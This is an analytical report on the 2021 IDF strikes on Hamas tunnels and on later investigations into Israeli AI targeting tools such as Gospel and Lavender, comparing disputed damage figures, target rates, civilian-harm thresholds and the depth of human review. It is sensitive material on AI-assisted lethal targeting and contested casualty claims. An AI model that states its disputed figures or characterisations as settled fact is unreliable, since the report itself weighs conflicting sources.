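Estimates of the damage have differed from the start. On the morning after the big attack, the IDF was still trying to work out what it had hit. Two days later, *IDF has destroyed arch-terrorist Mohammed Deif's magnum opus* (Siryoti, 2021) reported that the IDF had destroyed the network in less than an hour. When the ceasefire came, the IDF's spokesman, Hidai Zilberman, gave a lower figure of about 100 kilometres, according to *Israel destroyed 100 km of Hamas tunnels and killed 25 top operatives* (Shoval, 2021). If Hamas had 500 kilometres of tunnels, four-fifths of the network survived by the IDF's own count.

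Sinwar gave much lower figures. In May he said that only 5 per cent of the 500 kilometres was damaged, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hamas's Sinwar*. By June his figure was 3 per cent, and The Manila Times (2021) quoted his claim that Hamas had already repaired all the damage.

Hamas said much the same in private. Rosset's *Operation Guardian of the Walls as a watershed moment in Hamas' strategy* examines documents that the IDF later captured in Gaza, including the minutes of a July 2021 meeting in Beirut. There, a senior Hamas figure told officers of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that the Metro "was not damaged" and that the offensive tunnels had suffered only slightly. This is better evidence than a speech, but the speaker still had a motive to play down the damage. A month earlier, Sinwar had written of a plan to ask Iran for $20 million a month while Iran was still impressed by Hamas's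 performance.

The two sides' figures may be so far apart because they measure different things. An air force source told +972 Magazine that a bunker-buster bomb has a blast radius of a few metres. Even on the generous assumption that each bomb wrecked 20 metres of tunnel, the 450 missiles in the midnight attack would have destroyed nine kilometres. If all 1,768 missiles that OHCHR counted in the whole campaign had hit tunnels, the total would have been about 35 kilometres. The IDF's 100 kilometres makes more sense as the combined length of the tunnels that it hit somewhere. Sinwar's percentages, which come to between 15 and 25 kilometres, might be the stretches that Hamas had to dig out again. A tunnel with three breaks in it is useless until somebody repairs it, so the IDF's figure would measure the length of tunnel temporarily closed.

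Israeli officials later emphasised the attack's effect on Hamas's thinking. After an Israeli television investigation in April 2022 exposed failures in the tunnel attack, the IDF replied that it had met its goals and that Hamas now understood that the IDF could strike underground. A month later Amit Saar, head of research in Military Intelligence, maintained that the IDF had destroyed what Hamas built. He added that there would be more tunnels, but that Hamas's fighters now knew they could die in them.

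He was right that Hamas took the danger seriously. Hazoot said Hamas bought 1,300 blast doors, added ventilation shafts to disperse gas, and began digging tunnels with twists and turns. But these changes made the network harder to attack, and Hamas did not give up on fighting from underground. According to DW, the IDF's later inquiry into the attack of 7 October 2023 treated the 2021 war as a turning point. DW noted that the IDF had publicly concluded at the time of that war that large parts of the Metro were gone.

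The IDF may have sincerely believed this, because damage underground is very hard to check from the air. Lt. Col. Y. told Israel Hayom that a soldier on the surface can see whether he has hit his target, but underground "you have no real sense of whether you accomplished the mission".

### How much of the map came from AI?

Nobody has published an answer for Depth of Wisdom or any other program. The only figure for AI's share comes from Israel National News, which reported that the IDF used AI to find half of the hundreds of targets, such as rocket launchers, that it destroyed in the first days of fighting. That figure may not apply to tunnels, which are much harder to see from the air than launchers.

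Later accounts confirm that AI played some part. Doron Feldman, a researcher at Tel Aviv University, told The Jerusalem Post that AI-assisted technologies had helped map and locate the tunnels. Andrews describes three uses: searching images for signs that people might miss, predicting likely routes from the terrain and earlier tunnels, and combining readings from different sensors. He calls AI especially valuable in Gaza because there are so many tunnels, but describes it as a growing capability alongside older methods, including radar, searches on foot, informants and prisoner interrogations. An informant who has walked through a tunnel can describe a route that left no trace on the surface.

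The IDF could now test its map properly by comparing what its analysts had marked in May 2021 with its records of thousands of shafts that soldiers have examined, leaving out tunnels that Hamas dug later. It has not published such a comparison, which would show how many shafts the analysts had found, how many they had missed, and how many of their marks were farm wells. If the IDF also recorded which marks began as software suggestions, it could work out AI's share.

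## What did later investigations find about Israeli AI targeting?

On 7 October 2023 a Hamas-led attack killed around 1,200 people in Israel, and the war that followed led to four major investigations of the IDF's targeting software, mainly Gospel and Lavender. Three of them, two by +972 Magazine with Local Call and one by The Washington Post, rely largely on Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. In the fourth, Human Rights Watch mostly analyses evidence that others had published, but adds one discovery of its own.

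### More targets than in any earlier war

+972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'*, published on 30 November 2023, examined why the IDF had not run out of targets in the 2023 Gaza war. It drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence and collected the IDF's target totals for earlier campaigns. Dividing those totals by the length of each campaign gives the number of targets per day.

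| Campaign | Targets attacked | Days | Targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| May 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| From 7 October 2023 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The IDF struck targets more slowly in the "first AI war" than in its 2012 campaign, which it fought before it had a targeting directorate. It may have chosen a slower pace in 2021, or counted targets differently, but AI did not produce an obvious jump in the number of strikes. Sources who had served in 2021 also told the magazine that the air force had no targets of military value left after ten days, which agrees with what Zitun reported at the time.

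The jump came in 2023. Adam Raz, an Israeli historian who has interviewed soldiers and commanders about Unit 8200's AI, told Dwoskin that the IDF hit about two targets a minute at the height of the bombing. That would be 2,880 in a day, nearly seven times the average for the first 35 days, so it can only describe short bursts. The +972 investigation attributed the faster pace partly to Gospel. The IDF had said in a press release on 2 November that Gospel helped it to "produce targets at a fast pace". According to Dwoskin, the release linked the program to 12,000 bombed targets. A former intelligence officer told +972 that the emphasis was "on quantity and not on quality". Someone who had worked in the targeting directorate said that its staff felt judged on how many targets they produced.

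But the IDF had also widened what it was willing to attack. Its officers use the term "power targets" for high-rises and public buildings whose destruction is supposed to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. The IDF struck nine of them in May 2021 and 1,329 in the first five days of the new war, when they made up about half of everything it hit. Finding a tower block doesn't require AI, although software may help to find a Hamas office inside one. The sources said that the IDF had also begun to mark the homes of junior Hamas members, which it had not done regularly before. No published figures separate the effect of these decisions from Gospel's.

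The IDF replied that it attacks military targets, not civilians, and that Hamas uses Gaza's population as a human shield. It did not address the magazine's questions about particular strikes.

### Scoring people

Gospel marks buildings and other structures. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published by +972 and Local Call on 3 April 2024, described a second system, Lavender, that marks people. The investigation relied on six intelligence officers who had been involved in using AI to choose people to kill. They said that after 7 October the IDF decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as someone it could bomb at home, a method it had previously reserved for senior commanders. Analysts would have taken far too long to build a case against each of tens of thousands of men, so the IDF used Lavender.

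Lavender starts with information about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, looks for features they share, and rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they match. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target. Human Rights Watch (2024) studied a presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI and data science and identified positive unlabeled learning as the likely technique. In this kind of machine learning, the program learns from some confirmed examples of what it is looking for and a much larger unclassified group, without a list of confirmed civilians.

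A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 that year, lists features that might raise a person's score, such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. These are weak signs in wartime, when people flee their homes and lend each other phones.

Human Rights Watch concluded that the process relies heavily on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That is too strong as a criticism of the technique, because people can check a sample of the results and measure how often they are right. According to Abraham, the IDF did this about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had marked and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The IDF then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the evidence behind each name.

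Lavender marked about 37,000 people at its peak. If a tenth of them were mistakes, it wrongly marked about 3,700. The true number could be higher. A senior officer, B., said that the IDF lowered the required score on days when it ran short of targets, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police officers and civil defence workers. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data also included civil defence workers. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted such people as correctly marked.

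The 10 per cent figure also leaves out a different kind of mistake. Lavender could be right about a man who had since given his phone to his son or brother, and the IDF would then bomb the wrong person. B. said this happened often.

Before a strike on a junior suspect, B. spent about 20 seconds checking that the target was male. Other software, including Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home. Two sources said that in the first weeks the IDF allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior member, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. Fifteen deaths for each of the 37,000 people on the list would total 555,000, about a quarter of Gaza's population, so the IDF cannot have struck most of them with civilian deaths near that limit.

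The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior members lasted only a week or two, partly to save bombs. If so, it was ending around the time the IDF approved automatic use of the lists. Another source said the tracking programs did not take in everyone Lavender had marked until a few weeks later, when ground troops had entered Gaza. B. recalled that the civilian limit fell from 15 to five after a week and then rose again. The sources may have worked in different rooms under different orders, and the rules clearly changed quickly, so none of these numbers can be taken as the policy for the whole war.

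The IDF denied that it had a kill list or used AI to incriminate people. It told the magazine that an analyst must independently verify every target and that it assesses the expected harm to civilians for each attack.

### Guessing who is at home

Human Rights Watch's own discovery concerned the other half of the calculation, the number of civilians nearby. In May 2024 it found what looked like operational data in the source code of the IDF's public evacuation website, where the IDF had apparently left it by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and listed each block's population, civilian movements and cumulative number of attacks. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the IDF used the data, but the data resembled press descriptions of a system that tracked evacuation through mobile phones.

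A soldier described to Dwoskin how one unit used such estimates in a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Software counted the phones connecting to a nearby tower to estimate how many people were still in the district, then divided that estimate by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, a light turned green and the building could go to a commander for a decision. In a district of 10,000 people where an estimated 2,000 remained, a building would pass at 20 per cent even if all its residents were still inside. The soldier was also troubled that the method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had died, at a time when Israel had cut off Gaza's electricity. He thought ringing residents would have been slower but more accurate.

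### Arabic and the missed warning

Dwoskin's investigation revealed the most about Unit 8200 itself. Two former senior leaders told her that an internal audit had found that some of the unit's Arabic-language tools misunderstood slang and key phrases. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the word for watermelon, to mean a bomb, and the software could not detect when a speaker meant the fruit. Commanders could not easily allow for such errors because the unit's reports did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from a human analyst's.

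Under Sariel, the unit cut its Arabic specialists and removed several leaders who resisted AI. By 7 October 2023, 60 per cent of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier. Two former senior leaders said these changes had weakened a "culture of warning" in which even a junior analyst could take a concern straight to a top commander. An experienced analyst had found Hamas's plans for breaking through the border but could not get a meeting with the unit's commanders in time.

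This is good evidence that Unit 8200 failed to act on what it knew, but weaker evidence that AI was the reason. Organisations without AI also ignore junior staff, and the leaders who blamed the technology may have lost the argument about it. Still, the IDF seems to have drawn a similar lesson. Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'*, an Israeli summary of the investigation, reports that the unit has since looked for more Arabic speakers, some to evaluate its AI systems.

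The success of May 2021 may have added to the overconfidence. That year, Israeli military intelligence briefed Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America. He told Dwoskin that the senior commanders only wanted to talk about "the world's first AI war" and believed they had a very good picture of what was happening inside Gaza.

### How much did human review mean?

The IDF (2024) published its fullest defence, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026. The IDF says that Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to investigate, and that Lavender is a database that connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups. In the process it describes, an analyst must examine the evidence, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander then decides whether to attack.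 The IDF also says that a suggestion from either tool cannot be the only basis for a target, and that the tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error.

In 2025, a former senior officer who had helped lead the IDF's digital transformation went further, telling The Jerusalem Post that the claim that AI had wrongly identified targets was "a lie". He said that AI made it possible to be "more moral" by separating fighters from civilians, and that high-ranking officers independently check what the software finds. He gave no error rate or other evidence that would let an outsider compare the two accounts.

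Much of the IDF's statement describes what its rules require, while the anonymous officers describe what they did. These accounts could both be true, because officers can break rules or follow them in a perfunctory way, such as by reviewing a target only by listening for a male voice for 20 seconds. But the accounts contradict each other on some points. The IDF says that it weighs civilian harm for each strike and never by category, whereas the officers described a fixed number for each rank.

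The IDF has also become more modest in describing its tools. In its November 2023 press release, it said that Gospel produced targets, but in the later statement it said that Gospel only suggests subjects for research. Its description of Lavender as a database is hard to reconcile with the lecture by Col. Yoav of Unit 8200, whose slides +972 and Local Call obtained. He said of a system much like Lavender, "We rank the results and determine the threshold", though he too stressed that people make the decisions.

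Dwoskin's sources support a middle position. They said that vetting took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war the IDF reduced the human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one, and some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirming the prediction at all. Another source said that at times the only check was that the target was male, which matches Abraham's account. (Some of the same people may have spoken to both reporters, so the match is less impressive than it would be if the sources were known to be different.)

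The officers' testimony, especially B.'s account of his own conduct, is better evidence of cursory review than the number of strikes. Noah Sylvia argued in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* (July 2024) that there were too many strikes for people to have thoroughly analysed each one. But Dwoskin reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war. If each worked eight hours a day, that was more than five hours of staff time for each of the 429 targets the IDF attacked daily. Many of them must have had other work, and they also reviewed targets that the IDF didn't attack, but the IDF could probably have spent much more than 20 seconds on each target.

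Human Rights Watch sent the IDF detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no answer when it published its analysis in September. It did not call the tools autonomous weapons, because a person decides separately whether to attack. The laws of war presume people to be civilians, and Human Rights Watch objected that a suspicion score can reverse that presumption if nobody examines the score properly. It wrote that if soldiers acted on the tools' output without enough scrutiny and harmed civilians, the attacks would break the laws of war and could be war crimes.

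### Software or rules?

Sylvia's views have changed more about the software than about who is responsible. In the first RUSI commentary, Sylvia doubted that Gospel could create targets by itself and argued that Israeli personnel had knowingly approved every strike. By July 2024 Sylvia acknowledged that the reporting on Lavender had challenged many assumptions, but still blamed failures of accuracy "solely on human choices". In *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza*, Sylvia (2025) judged that the IDF was using AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it. These are interpretations of other people's reporting, and Sylvia noted that nobody without access to the systems can determine exactly what they do. A commentator in The National's *Israel’s AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024) likewise blamed the wrong rules, not malfunctioning machines.

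Ben Daniel's essay *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), published by +972 on 30 November, gives the software a much larger role. Ben Daniel calls the war a genocide and argues that Israel's leaders supplied the intent and AI the means, and that the killing could not have happened on such a scale without AI. The essay relies mainly on published reports. According to one, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said at a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. When told that the army did not have that many approved targets, Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets", and ordered it to bring down buildings.

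The exchange shows that the government wanted more targets than the IDF could approve. But it weakens the claim that AI was indispensable, since a prime minister who doesn't care about targets might have ordered the bombing without them. Ben Daniel argues more persuasively that AI gave the bombing legal cover by turning it into thousands of separate strikes that officers could approve one at a time.

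The IDF already had Gospel in May 2021, so comparing that fighting with the first weeks of the war helps to separate the two explanations. Palestinian deaths rose from about 24 a day to more than 300, a thirteenfold increase, using OHCHR's count for 2021 and the UN figure of 11,078 deaths by 11 November 2023. The number of targets attacked each day only tripled. Deaths per target therefore rose more than fourfold, which faster target production cannot explain by itself. The rest of the increase must have come from what the IDF attacked, when and with which weapons, and, from late October, from the fighting on the ground. Most of these were decisions for commanders. They chose to strike men at home, and three of Abraham's sources said that the IDF used only unguided bombs on junior members because guided ones were expensive.

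The software and the rules are hard to separate completely, though. The order to pursue every member of Hamas's military wing would have had little effect if analysts had still needed to investigate each man by hand. Where's Daddy? also made it easy to find these men with their families. But the IDF had bombed family homes without these tools. In 2014 such attacks killed 606 Palestinians, about a quarter of the civilian dead. AI probably allowed the IDF to extend an old practice to far more people.

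Lavender may also explain less of the later killing. Ben Daniel calls the killing of junior suspects with their families the war's defining feature, but Abraham reported in April 2024 that the IDF had stopped mass-producing such targets, partly because of American pressure and partly because it had destroyed or damaged most of the homes. About 15,000 Palestinians died in the first six weeks, roughly a fifth of the more than 72,000 deaths that Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded by February 2026. Gospel could have contributed to many of the later deaths, but the evidence about Lavender comes mostly from the early period.

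### What applies to May 2021

The IDF confirmed in its statement that it first used Gospel operationally in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool Unit 8200 said was first used in Gaza that year was Lavender or something built on the same technology, and Dwoskin dates Lavender's development to 2020. But the speaker in the lecture about the 2021 tool described finding commanders of missile squads, and B. said that Israel did not routinely track junior members before October 2023. There is no evidence that in 2021 the IDF let officers adopt the software's lists automatically or applied the limits on civilian casualties that it used later.

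Some findings concern the May 2021 war. +972's sources said that the al-Jalaa tower, which housed the Associated Press and Al Jazeera, was a power target. The IDF, which destroyed the tower that month, had called it a Hamas military target. One source said that high-rises were bombed that month partly to give Israelis "a victory image". The concerns about Unit 8200's culture also cover the period of the war, since Sariel took command three months before it.

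None of the four investigations explains what Alchemist or Depth of Wisdom does.
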